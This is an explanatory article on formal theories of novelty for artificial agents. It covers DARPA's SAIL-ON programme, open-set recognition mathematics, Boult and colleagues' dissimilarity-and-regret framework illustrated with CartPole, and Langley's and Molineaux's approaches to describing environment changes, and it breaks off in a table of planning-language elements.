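# Formal theories and hierarchies of novelty for artificial agents

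## What novelty means for an artificial agent

In artificial intelligence research, novelty is anything an agent encounters that falls outside its experience, its knowledge, or its designers' assumptions about its environment. An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal, such as a robot, a chess program, or a language model with access to a computer. Most agents do well only while their surroundings stay as they were during design or training. Since 2019, researchers, many of them funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, have tried to define exactly what makes those surroundings novel, but they have not agreed on one definition.

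Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle designed to work near the surface along a coast, where its control software is reliable. The vehicle then enters a region with different physical characteristics. It encounters unfamiliar kelp that can foul its propellers, predators that may attack it, and currents strong enough to drag it off course. Near a volcanic vent, it meets upward currents unlike any it has handled and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries.

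All of this is novel, but in different senses. The kelp is new to the vehicle but not to the world, since it has presumably grown there for a very long time. It may also be contrary to the vehicle's design, but not if the engineers expected weed of some sort and put guards on the propellers. A vent that opened last week is new to the world as well as to the vehicle. A current too strong for the controller can be contrary to the design but still familiar, if the vehicle has encountered it every week for a year and nobody has revised the software.

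### An agent and its world

CartPole, a standard test problem for learning programs, is simple enough to help define the terms. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a version based on work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A cart moves along a frictionless track, with a pole attached to it by a joint that has no motor. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, list what there is in this little world. Its state, which they write as w, includes gravity (9.8), the mass of the cart (1.0), the mass of the pole per unit of length (0.1), the pole's length (1.0), the force of a push (10.0), any sideways force on the cart (normally zero) and the time between updates (0.02 seconds), together with the present position and motion of cart and pole. Most of this is hidden from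 the agent. What it gets is an observation of four numbers:

x = (z, ż, φ, φ̇)

In CartPole, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The perceptual operator P maps a state w to an observation x, so that x = P(w). Here, P drops everything in the state except those four numbers. The agent has two actions, left and right, and must choose between them to keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of the vertical.

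An agent also has a world model, meaning its assumptions about what exists and how those things behave. Some assumptions are explicit. For example, one kind of CartPole agent simulates the result of each push before choosing, using a value for gravity written in its code. Others are implicit. An agent that has learned by trial and error which push goes with which observation stores no value for gravity, but the habits it learned under one gravity may not suit another. Langley separates the description of the environment from the agent's world model, which may use a different notation. Without that separation, one could not state that the world had changed but the model had not.

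Suppose that gravity in CartPole rises to 15 between one run and the next. The agent observes four numbers (position, angle and the two velocities), and none of them measures gravity directly. The first observation therefore looks like any other, and the change shows only in how the numbers move from one step to the next. The world is new and the agent's world model is out of date, even though each observation taken singly may be ordinary. Every run begins with random values between −0.05 and 0.05 for all four numbers, and Boult and colleagues do not count a different starting tilt drawn from that range as a novelty.

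### Closed worlds and open worlds

In a closed world, the designers have fixed in advance every kind of object, action and rule that the agent can encounter. Chess is a closed world. Nobody has seen most of its possible positions, but none of them contains a new kind of piece. In an open world, the agent can encounter kinds of things or rules that neither it nor its designers planned for.

Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes an image classifier that he and his collaborators trained to recognise freshwater invertebrates, because the mix of species in a stream is a sign of what has polluted it. They used 54 kinds, with about 100 specimens of each, and reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. But a useful program of this sort quickly meets things it was not trained on. The United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net dipped into a real stream also brings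 up leaves and trash. The classifier can only answer with one of its 54 kinds, so it will misclassify a leaf as an invertebrate. In 2011 the group estimated that the system had a 20 per cent error rate in separating new kinds from the 54 it was trained on, and Dietterich judges that the classifier was unusable until somebody solved that problem.

He describes four regions, each inside the next: the task, what the system can represent, what its designer knows, and what is possible. In a narrow system such as the insect classifier, the first two coincide. In large models trained on all the data their makers can find, the second nearly fills the third. A Onewheel, a self-balancing board that rides on a single wheel, may still be novel to such a model, but the model should have the features to represent it and tell it apart from known objects. The fourth region still extends beyond the other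 three and is presumably unbounded.

The phrase "closed-world assumption" has a strict and a loose meaning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean that the data a system receives in use come from the same probability distribution as its training data. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean only that no new classes appear, so the distribution may shift in other ways. A self-driving car trained by day and used at night violates the strict assumption but not the loose one. The loose meaning is more helpful for agents, provided it excludes new actions and rules as well as new classes of object, because almost any change in the weather would violate the strict assumption.

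### Noise, anomaly, surprise and distribution shift

Noise, the random variation already present in the world or the sensors, is one of several ideas that are easy to mistake for novelty. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) illustrates the difference with Monopoly. An unlucky roll of the two dice is part of the ordinary game, but adding a third die changes the game. Players become less likely to land on one property after another in the same colour group, so owning the whole group earns less. Noise can also hide a novelty. Langley hypothesizes that noisier perception would slow an agent in detecting a change without affecting how well it then diagnoses or repairs the fault. Boult and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the world stays the same but a random sensing error produces an input that puts the agent in an unexpected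 state. Whether that counts as novel depends on whether one considers the world or the agent.

An anomaly, or outlier, is a data point far from the rest. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which lies far outside the range of the company's other salaries, although everybody knows that such salaries exist. Yang and colleagues report that researchers often use "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" interchangeably, and one branch of anomaly detection poses the same formal problem as novelty detection. The two differ in purpose, because anomaly detection tends to treat the odd case as an error or a fraud, while novelty detection keeps it as something to learn from.

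Surprise is a mismatch between what an agent expected and what it observed. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain that judging surprise requires a prediction, while judging novelty requires a memory of past experience. A poker player who has held one royal flush in her life would reasonably be surprised to be dealt another, even though the hand is not new to her. An event can also be novel without being surprising. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that greets hotel guests by name. A guest it has never seen is novel to it, but new guests are to be expected at a hotel.

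Novelty and surprise also have mathematical definitions, which do not always match the dictionary ones. In the model of human behaviour in *Novelty is not surprise*, surprise is a property of a transition and measures how unexpected the next state is, given the current state, the action and a learned world model. Novelty is a property of a state and measures how infrequent that state has been, so it fades gradually rather than vanishing at the first encounter. Barto and colleagues also review a measure by Itti and Baldi, who start with a probability distribution over models of the world, update it on new data, and define surprise as the relative entropy between the distributions before and after. This measure is limited as an account of novelty because, if no model in the set describes what has just happened, the update can only shift probability among the existing models.

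Distribution shift, the broadest of these ideas, is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives later. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) divides it along two axes. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but other features change, as when a vision system trained on daytime images is used at night. In semantic shift, new categories appear, as when a system with no category for bicycles is shown one. Open-set recognition is the problem of detecting new categories while still classifying the old ones correctly. Nearly everyone counts the bicycle as a novelty. Nightfall is a less clear case, because it brings no new kind of object but does violate the design if the designers assumed daylight.

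### The SAIL-ON programme

Much of the formal work on novelty comes from DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), announced in February 2019. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the programme manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of a chess game whose rules change partway through. The board might grow, rooks might begin to move like bishops, or the aim might become to capture all the opponent's pawns. An AI system would have to recognise that the world had changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and then update its model of the world.

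DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed in March. It defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". It also sets a goal of producing "an accurate and accepted theory of novelty", with measures that correspond to how much difficulty a novelty causes AI systems. The program was planned to run for 42 months, in one phase of 18 months and two of 12. Some teams were to build generators of novelty, others were to build agents that could cope with it, and a government team was to check the results and test the agents on a military application. The call included a draft hierarchy of novelty types and invited corrections to it. The final version has eight types.

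*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme ran from 2019 to 2023 with ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. A firewall separated the two groups. In earlier work, the people who designed an agent had often designed its tests too, so they had already thought of the supposed novelties. The test domains included CartPole, Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition.

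Kejriwal and Thomas remark that the working definition is broad, and their Monopoly examples illustrate this. Boardwalk and Park Place are the two blue properties on the American board, and a player must own both before building on either. If only Boardwalk is recoloured lime green, which no other property has, its owner can build on it at once. If both are recoloured lime green, play goes on much as before. Both changes violate an assumption about the board, but only the first gives a player reason to play differently.

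The definition also does not specify whose assumptions count. One passage of the call refers to assumptions "in an agent's model of the external world", and another to assumptions about the world, where "the world" means a domain such as chess. Holder and colleagues refer to the designer's assumptions. An agent may have a poorer model of its surroundings than its designers do, in which case something can contradict the agent's model without contradicting theirs.

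### How researchers use the term now

Later definitions put more weight on performance. Holder and colleagues characterise open-world AI by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance because the designers did not anticipate the conditions or the training data did not cover them. The agent must then detect, characterise and accommodate the novelty with little time and experience. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) define open-world learning as the capacity to maintain or regain performance when novelties enter the environment. A novelty in their experiments is a change to a game's rules or scoring. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully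 developed system should go beyond recovery and get better at handling adverse events by experiencing them, as an immune system does.

The term is also applied to agents built on large language models. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study agents that work through a computer's command line. They take a run in which an agent succeeded, find an assumption on which the success depended, and change the environment so that the assumption fails but the same task can still be solved. For instance, if the agent wrote its results to a certain directory, they might make that directory read-only. On one set of 140 task pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.0 per cent of the original tasks and 74.5 per cent of the altered ones. The study kept only alterations that defeat a known solution to the original task, so the drop does not measure how much ordinary software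 changes would reduce an agent's success rate. The read-only directory is novel only in relation to a plan that involves writing to it, since such directories are common and GPT-5.5 has almost certainly met descriptions of them many times in training.

Formal theories define novelty as distance from past experience, a change to the environment, a failure of the agent's knowledge, or absence from the set of hypotheses an agent can consider. SAIL-ON's hierarchy sorts novelties by which element of the world is new. Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether novelty is relative to an agent. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for open-world agents, treats it as "intrinsically agent-relative", but a change to the environment can be defined without mentioning any agent. The second is whether a list of possible novelties can be complete. Langley wants a formalism for stating the ways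 a world can change, while Boult and colleagues hold that any theory that generates novelties must leave some out. The third is whether any theory predicts which novelties are hard. Holder and colleagues concede that SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance.

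## Novelty as distance from past experience

One family of theories defines something as novel if it lies far enough from everything the agent has encountered before. The mathematics began in computer vision, with classifiers that, like Dietterich's insect classifier, could not reject unfamiliar objects.

### Open-set recognition

A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which makes the image a point x in a space of many dimensions. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), by Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, describes a classifier that has learned to tell dogs from frogs and birds. The classifier is a support vector machine, then a standard method, which draws a flat boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. It labels everything on one side of the boundary a dog. An image of a raccoon, an animal absent from the training images,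 may fall on that side but far from any image of a dog. The classifier still labels it a dog, because the dog region extends without limit.

Scheirer and colleagues use the term "open space" for the region far from any known data. The training data give no reason to prefer one label to another there, so assigning any label is a risk. To measure that risk, let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. Let S be a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class, and let O be the open space inside it. The open space risk is

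R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The risk is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any dog in the training data. Suppose a classifier uses only body weight, its training dogs weigh 5 to 40 kilograms, and S runs from 0 to 100 kilograms. If the classifier labels everything above 5 kilograms a dog, the labelled region spans 95 kilograms, 60 of which are open space, so the risk is 60/95, or about 0.63. If the label stops at 45 kilograms, the risk falls to 5/40, or 0.125.

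A flat boundary does much worse with more features. Scheirer and colleagues put one ball of radius r around the training data and a larger one of radius R around that, and count everything between the two as open. For a boundary that labels half of the space, the risk is about 1 − (r/R)^d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and an outer ball twice as wide as the inner one, the risk is 0.999. Their classifier adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so the dog region becomes a slab. The slab excludes the raccoon but still extends without limit in its other directions.

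A classifier could bring its open space risk to zero by recognising almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises a sum,

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the empirical risk, a measure of the errors on the training data, and λ sets how much those errors count. They present their formula for R_O as only one of several possible ones.

They also measure how open a problem is:

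openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If the insect classifier, with 54 kinds both to learn and to identify, had to work in a stream containing all 1,200 American species, the openness would be 1 − √(108/1,254), or about 71 per cent. The formula requires the number of classes the system will encounter, which nobody knows in an open world. Experimenters get around this by testing the classifier on classes they know but left out of its training.

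### From rejecting a class to learning it

Rejecting an unfamiliar object is of limited use if the system rejects it again the next day. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines a task that goes beyond rejection. The system first labels each input as one of its known classes or as unknown (label 0). People then sort the unknowns into classes and name them, though ideally this step would be automatic. Finally, the system adds the new classes to the ones it knows, without retraining from scratch, and continues labeling inputs.

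Their method, Nearest Non-Outlier, represents each class i by the average μ_i of its examples. The score of an input x for that class falls steadily with distance:

f_i(x) = c (1 − ‖x − μ_i‖ / τ)

Here c is a positive constant, τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero, and the distance measure is one the system learned during training. If the input scores zero or less for every class, the system labels it unknown. To add a class, the system computes one more average.

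Bendale and Boult explain why an ordinary classifier cannot reliably detect unknown inputs by rejecting those to which it assigns a low probability. Such classifiers usually pass their scores through a softmax, a formula that makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1. In the formula they examine, the probabilities depend only on the differences between an input's distances to the class averages. With two classes, an input at distances of 100 and 110 gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−5), or 0.993, for the nearer class, the same as an input at distances of 1 and 11. An input can therefore be far from every known class and still receive a near-certain label. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of the field, states that "uncertain is not unknown", and an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system.

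Bendale and Boult tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 500 known categories and 500 unknown ones, it improved on the unmodified nearest-average method by almost 74 per cent. The unmodified method was easy to beat because it cannot reject anything, so it misclassifies every picture from an unknown category. A version that rejected pictures with low softmax probabilities did about as badly.

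They also prove that a suitable threshold can make the open space risk of a method like theirs arbitrarily small, but they add that at zero risk the classifier may hardly generalise at all. They chose the threshold τ by treating some training categories as unknown and keeping the value that best separated them from the rest. Changing that value by 20 per cent made little difference. But they still fitted the threshold to the unknowns they had available, and other kinds of unknowns might need a different one.

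### From classes of object to whole environments

A change in gravity introduces no new class of object, so an open-set classifier has nothing to reject. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz et al., 2021), the conference version of the paper that supplied the CartPole terms, applies the idea of distance to whole environments as well as images.

At time t, the world state w_t is a list of d′ numbers. The perceptual operator P maps it to the observation x_t = P(w_t), a list of d numbers, where d is no larger than d′. P includes the agent's sensors and any processing of their data before the agent receives it, and all of P counts as external to the agent.

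The agent has an internal state s. In the CartPole agent that simulates each push before choosing, s is the list of values it uses in the simulation, gravity among them. A state recognition function f takes the latest observation and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action:

(s_t, a_t) = f_t(x_t, s_{t−1})

A classifier also fits this scheme, since the class it reports counts as its action. The action and the current world state determine the next world state, w_{t+1} = T(w_t, a_t), possibly with some randomness. The real world may change in ways no such function covers. The agent's internal states may include a set N, which the agent enters when it judges that the world is novel. N can be empty, in which case the agent cannot register novelty.

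Next comes the agent's experience. The paper's term is the experience tensor, which is simply the list of world states up to the present:

E_t = {w_1, …, w_t}

The list records what the agent has been through, whether or not the agent observed or remembers it. If gravity has been 9.8 throughout, 9.8 is in the list even though the agent never saw that figure. Each list is specific to one agent's history. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) therefore object, in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, that two agents can face the same novelty only if their histories are identical.

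Two task-dependent dissimilarity functions compare states, D_w as states of the world and D_o as the agent would observe them. Neither has to follow the rules of an ordinary distance. Two different states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference is irrelevant to the task, and the dissimilarity of A from B can differ from that of B from A. The theory uses this weaker notion because human judgements of likeness are known to break the rules of distance. Each function has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o, above which a state counts as novel.

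Regret is the last component. The observation regret of an action is

R_o(x_t, a_t) = ℓ(x_t, a_t) − ℓ(x_t, a*_t)

where ℓ is the loss and a* is the best action open to an agent with the same observation. In CartPole the loss is 1 if the pole or the cart goes out of bounds and 0 otherwise. World regret R_w makes the same comparison with full knowledge of the world, and agent regret R_f applies to the particular agent, which may be worse than the best one. World and observation regret coincide in ordinary CartPole. The authors imagine an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. Somebody who knew where the pendulum was could dodge it, while the best agent limited to four numbers could not, so the two regrets could come apart.

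### Three definitions and their combinations

Let w′ be the state in question at time t. It is a world novelty if

min over w in E_{t−1} of D_w(w, w′) > δ_w

In words, even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from w′ by more than the threshold. It is an observation novelty if

min over w in E_{t−1} of D_o(w, w′) > δ_o

which is the same test applied to what the agent would observe. And the observation x = P(w′) is an agent novelty if the agent, on receiving x, enters a state in N or cannot match x to any internal state. World and observation novelty depend on what has happened to the agent, whereas agent novelty is the agent's own verdict.

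The subscript t−1 is needed because E_t already contains the present state, which has zero dissimilarity from itself and so could never be novel. The preprint by Boult and colleagues compares w′ with E_t. The conference version corrects this, but a related problem remains. Suppose that gravity changes at step 100. By step 101 the agent's experience includes a state with the new gravity, and in the paper's CartPole measure any two states from the same world have zero dissimilarity. Read literally, the definition makes the change a world novelty for only one step, or 0.02 seconds, although an agent might need far longer to notice it. Elsewhere the paper describes the comparison as one with "the experience of some non-novel worlds", which suggests a record that stops when the world changes. Anyone testing an agent would need to use such a record.

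Each of the three definitions can hold or fail independently, and the combinations have names. A unanimous novelty meets all three: the world has changed, the change shows in the observations, and the agent notices. An imperceptible novelty is a world novelty that is not an observation novelty, so the agent cannot react to it directly. In a faux novelty, the world state is not novel but the observation is, or the agent judges that it is. An ignored novelty is one in the world or in the observations that the agent does not register.

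Two further subtypes depend on regret. A managed novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret. A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly. The paper advises evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in scoring, since a test that includes them can penalise an agent for missing something it could not observe. The subtypes overlap, and the paper's full table has 32 cells, with entries such as "Imperceptible Ignored" and "Faux Nuisance".

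### Four changes to CartPole

CartPole shows how the definitions work, but it needs a dissimilarity measure first. The simplest would be the ordinary distance between two observations. On that measure a change in gravity, which no single observation need reveal, would often be no observation novelty at all. Ordinary distance also depends on the choice of units, and it would count a different starting tilt as a difference between worlds. Boult and colleagues therefore compare predictions:

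D_o(w, w′) = average of [P(T(M(w, x′), a*)) − P(T(M(w′, x′), a*))]²

The calculation takes an agent that is optimal in the old world w, runs it in the new world w′, and records each observation x′. For each x′, M sets up two copies of the cart and pole with that visible position and motion, one with the hidden values of the old world and the other with those of the new. Both copies receive the same push a*. The dissimilarity is the squared difference between the two resulting observations, averaged over the run and over different starting positions. In effect, it is the old agent's average error in predicting the new world.

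The measure is asymmetric because it takes the optimal agent for one world and runs it in the other. Gravity, for example, has no effect on a perfectly upright pole and more effect the further the pole leans. The dissimilarity between two gravities therefore depends on how far the pole leans during the run. The pole may lean less when an agent made for strong gravity runs in weak gravity than when an agent made for weak gravity runs in strong gravity.

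Suppose that at a single step the cart is at rest in the centre, the pole leans 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the right without rotating, and the agent pushes right. The standard CartPole equations give the pole an angular velocity of −0.277 radians per second after that step if gravity is 9.8, and −0.268 if it is 15. The squared difference between the two resulting observations is about 0.00007. If gravity stays at 9.8 but a sideways force of 5 to the right is added to the push of 10, the angular velocity becomes −0.423 and the cart moves faster, so the squared difference from the normal observation is about 0.03.

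World dissimilarity has the same form without P, so it also includes the hidden values. Gravity adds (15 − 9.8)², or about 27. In this example, the thresholds are 0.5 for the world and 0.00001 for observations, and the agent has a simple detector that reports novelty when its squared prediction error exceeds 0.01. The table adds two cases. In one, the environment contains a second cart and pole that the agent cannot see and that never touch the first, and the unseen pole's length changes from 1 to 2. In the other, a faulty sensor reports for one step that the pole leans by 0.5 radians when it leans by 0.05.

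| Change | World dissimilarity | Observation dissimilarity | Agent reports novelty | Regret | Subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity rises to 15 | 27: novel | 0.00007: novel | No | About zero | Ignored, managed |
| Sideways force of 5 | 25: novel | 0.03: novel | Yes | Above zero | Unanimous |
| Unseen pole doubles in length | At least 1: novel | 0: not novel | No | Zero | Imperceptible, managed |
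| Sensor glitch | 0: not novel | 0.2: novel | Yes | Zero | Faux |

The glitch causes no regret because the agent would have pushed right anyway. The unseen pole causes none as long as the score depends only on balancing. If the evaluators also deducted points for not reporting the change, world regret would rise while observation regret stayed at zero, and the case would become a nuisance novelty.

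How the glitch is classified depends on where the theory represents the sensor's condition. The preprint lets the perceptual operator vary over time, so a sensor can fail while the world stays the same. The conference version includes the condition of the hardware in the world state w, so a broken sensor is a change in w, and whoever defines D_w must decide whether that change counts. If it does, the glitch is a world novelty rather than a faux novelty.

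### The CartPole experiment

Boult and colleagues ran the experiment with the simulating agent, which looks one step ahead and picks the push that should leave the pole closest to upright and still. In making this choice, it gives nearly all the weight to the pole's angle and none to the cart's position. The agent does not adapt and always simulates with the original values. They varied the hidden values and measured both the dissimilarity and the agent's performance.

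As expected, dissimilarity rose, and the agent's prediction errors grew, as the true push force or sideways force moved further from the value in its simulation. The agent still balanced the pole just as well when gravity, the pole's length or the push force had changed, even though its simulations were wrong throughout. It failed only at extremes, when a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole out of bounds. A sideways force reduced performance, and stronger forces reduced it more.

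The paper describes the result for gravity and push force as surprising. It explains that the sideways force has an effect because it changes which action is best. If something is pushing the cart right, the agent should probably push left. The illustrative figures suggest why gravity is different. With gravity at 9.8, the agent predicts an angular velocity of −0.277 for a push to the right and 0.308 for a push to the left. With gravity at 15, the true values would be −0.268 and 0.316. The predictions are off, but a push to the right is clearly better in both cases, and the agent only has to choose between the two. Knowing the correct gravity would have been more useful to an agent that had to choose the exact strength of each push.

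Distance from experience and damage to performance are separate quantities, so the framework needs both dissimilarity and regret. Regret is the difference between the agent's loss and the best possible loss, which is zero when every available action leads to the same loss. This happens when the sideways force exceeds 10, because no push can overcome it and the pole is bound to fall. A change that makes the task impossible can therefore cause as little regret as one that makes no difference, and both count as managed under the definition, so evaluators need to record the loss as well as the regret.

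### Choosing the measure and the threshold

The classifications in the table depend on thresholds that people chose. If the observation threshold were 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the change in gravity would no longer be an observation novelty, and its label would switch from "ignored" to "imperceptible". This would imply that the agent could not have observed the change, rather than that it could have but missed it. The choice of units also matters, because world dissimilarity adds squared differences in gravity, length and force. Measuring the pole in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its contribution by 10,000.

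The framework's lead author later made much of the same criticism himself. In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) write that the earlier framework declared its thresholds without any meaningful discussion of how to estimate them, that it ignored uncertainty, and that comparing each new state with every past one takes too much computation to be practical.

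Their replacement estimates the threshold from data. They worked with a three-dimensional CartPole in which balls fly about and sometimes hit the cart. They ran 3,000 trials in the normal world and recorded 64 quantities, such as starting positions, speeds and errors of prediction. For each quantity they took the 100 most extreme values and fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extremes such as record floods. The threshold for a chosen probability p is then

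δ = μ + σ (−ln(1 − p))^(1/ξ)

where μ, σ and ξ are the location, scale and shape of the fitted curve. With p at 0.99, a value has to exceed 99 per cent of the fitted distribution of extremes before it counts as novel. Somebody still has to choose p, but p has a meaning that carries over from one quantity to another, which a bare threshold does not.

One group of authors designed the novelties, and another built the agent without knowing what they were. The agent detected every change to the balls themselves, after about four runs on average, and every change to how they moved, after about nine. It raised no false alarms. An otherwise identical detector based on the bell curve raised false alarms in 28 per cent of the trials with changed balls and 23 per cent of those with changed movement.

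In the other two categories, the agent detected only 3 per cent of relation novelties and 1 per cent of interaction novelties. Neither kind affected its balancing, and its developers class both as nuisance novelties. They also attribute the failure to their choice of measures. They had taken "interaction" to mean contact between the balls and the cart, but now suspect that it referred to how the balls affected one another, which their software could not detect because it pooled the data for all the balls. A better threshold would not have helped, since none of the 64 quantities measured the right thing. Choosing a dissimilarity function requires guessing in advance what sort of novelty will occur, which is hardest in an open world.

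### Who can apply the definitions

World novelty has a further difficulty, which the authors acknowledge. Only an oracle, an observer with access to the agent's full experience and to D_w, can determine that a world state is truly novel, because the agent sees only P(w) and never w itself. In a simulation, the oracle is whoever programmed the change. Langley's underwater vehicle has no such person, and nobody has a complete list of the states the ocean has been in while the vehicle was there.

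Observation novelty is only a little more accessible. An agent with the true D_o could build its detector from it, but in practice agents have to learn an approximation or rely on rules their programmers wrote, and they rarely store all their inputs. Agents can also only estimate their regret, even when they learn the right answer afterwards. The best decision on limited information sometimes turns out badly, and the agent may then compute a regret where there should be none.

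This makes world novelty a definition for examiners, who can state exactly what they changed and check an agent's reports against it, as SAIL-ON's evaluation teams had to do. The definition gives the agent no procedure to follow. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where the examiners know what they changed, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to monitor a system after its release.

Agent novelty has the opposite limitation, since it depends only on the agent's judgment. If the insect classifier receives a picture of a leaf and reports a stonefly with 99 per cent confidence, it has matched the picture to one of its ordinary internal states, though the wrong one. Boult and colleagues specify that this is not agent novelty. That seems perverse, because a confident error about something new is the failure that worries people most. By the same definition, if an agent reported novelty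 at every step, everything would count as agent novelty.

The definition is defensible if agent novelty means that the agent reports novelty, not that something is new to the agent. The leaf is then novel in the world and in the observations but not in the agent's report, and this combination identifies the error as an ignored novelty. The regret measures how much harm the mistake did. Counting confident errors as agent novelty would remove the distinction between noticing novelty and failing to notice it. However, agent novelty defined this way cannot express that, whatever the classifier reports, a leaf lies outside what it can represent. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) comes closer to expressing this by defining novelty relative to a model and its hypothesis set, the explanations it can consider.

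### A framework for many theories

The paper's answer to the complaint that it leaves so much open is that it never offered a single theory, and its title refers to "theories" in the plural. Each choice of world space, perceptual operator, dissimilarity functions, thresholds and regrets defines a different theory of novelty, and there are infinitely many for any task. The paper lists the items that anyone proposing a theory has to specify or deliberately leave out.

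A book that Boult and Scheirer edited for SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group in 2024 puts this into practice. Its chapters develop separate theories for CartPole in two and three dimensions, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. Each chapter defines dissimilarity and regret operators for its domain and reports experiments that test the theory's predictions.

The reply is sound but limited. With the framework, two research groups that disagree over whether a change in gravity is novel can find out whether they differ over the measure, the threshold or the agent, whereas before they might have argued about the word "novel". But because the framework yields infinitely many theories, it cannot itself be wrong about any particular novelty. Depending on the measure D_w and the threshold δ_w, a speck of dust on the track can count as a world novelty and an earthquake can fail to. Only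 a theory with all its items specified can fail a test, and if it passes, the result is evidence more for those choices than for the framework.

The framework also does not generate novelties. Its developers compare it to an equation such as f(x, y) = 0, which can define a shape by providing a test of whether a given point belongs to it, even if no one has a procedure for drawing it. They see this as a strength because they hold that any theory that generates novelties must be incomplete. An evaluator who needs a hundred new versions of CartPole can therefore use the framework to judge them, but needs another method to create them.

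## Novelty as a change made to the environment

The simplest way to create a new version of CartPole is to edit the old one, for example by raising gravity, adding a second cart or limiting how often the agent may push. Some researchers define novelty itself as the difference between an original environment and an altered one. Under this definition, an evaluator can determine what is new without knowing what the agent has experienced. A change also remains novel after the agent has experienced it, because the difference between a CartPole with gravity at 9.8 and one with gravity at 15 does not depend on how long the agent has spent in either.

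### Four things that can change

A theory of environmental change needs a way to describe environments. Langley outlines one in which an environment consists of a space-time setting, structures, processes and constraints, and a change can affect any of them.

The space-time setting defines how many dimensions the world has and how far they extend. It also includes fields, which are quantities that vary with place and time, such as the salinity of sea water or the grip of a road. One way to transform the setting is to make the viscosity of water, previously uniform, depend on location.

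Structures are the objects in the world and the categories they belong to, with attributes such as mass and temperature. Langley also includes the contents of agents' memories, such as their beliefs about who is an ally. Adding a new species to the sea, for example, is a structural transformation.

Processes change the structures over time. Physical processes, such as falling, happen whatever an agent does, while control processes, such as turning a wheel, happen only when one starts them. Perceptual processes translate objects in the world into an agent's perceptions. Adding hailstorms introduces a new physical process, and giving a vehicle a blind spot changes a perceptual one.

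Constraints limit what can happen. Some are physical laws, such as one that a reaction occurs only above a certain temperature, and a transformation could lower that temperature. Others are the goals and social norms of the other agents, which those agents can ignore when something matters more to them. Changing the rules of a race transforms a constraint of this second kind.

These ingredients interact, so changing one can alter how another behaves. For example, thicker water slows an underwater vehicle even if the rule for its propeller stays the same.

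Langley writes that a full theory of novelty would include a formalism for stating such changes, but he does not propose a notation. Researchers could use the formalism to specify paths through the space of possible worlds, he writes. He also wants simulators that read their objects, fields and processes from a configuration file, so that researchers could introduce a novelty by editing the file.

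### CartPole in a planning language

Molineaux and colleagues present their framework as the kind of theory Langley asked for. They build on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a family of languages that dates from 1998. Researchers use PDDL to describe a task to a planner, a program that works out which actions will achieve a goal. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which sets out what kinds of things exist and what can happen to them, and a problem, which gives one starting state and a goal.

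Their own language is the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language, or T-SAL. They illustrate it with a version of CartPole that can have several agents, several carts and some moving blocks. A T-SAL domain has five main elements:

| Element | What it describes | Example in CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Type | A kind of thing | Cart, block |
| Function | A property or relation with a value in every state | The velocity of a cart |
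| Action | A change that an agent can choose to make | Pushing a cart |
| Event | A sudden change that no agent chooses | An agent wins once its cart is almost still and its pole almost upright |
| Process | A gradual change that continues while certain conditions hold | The pole's angle changes as it swings |

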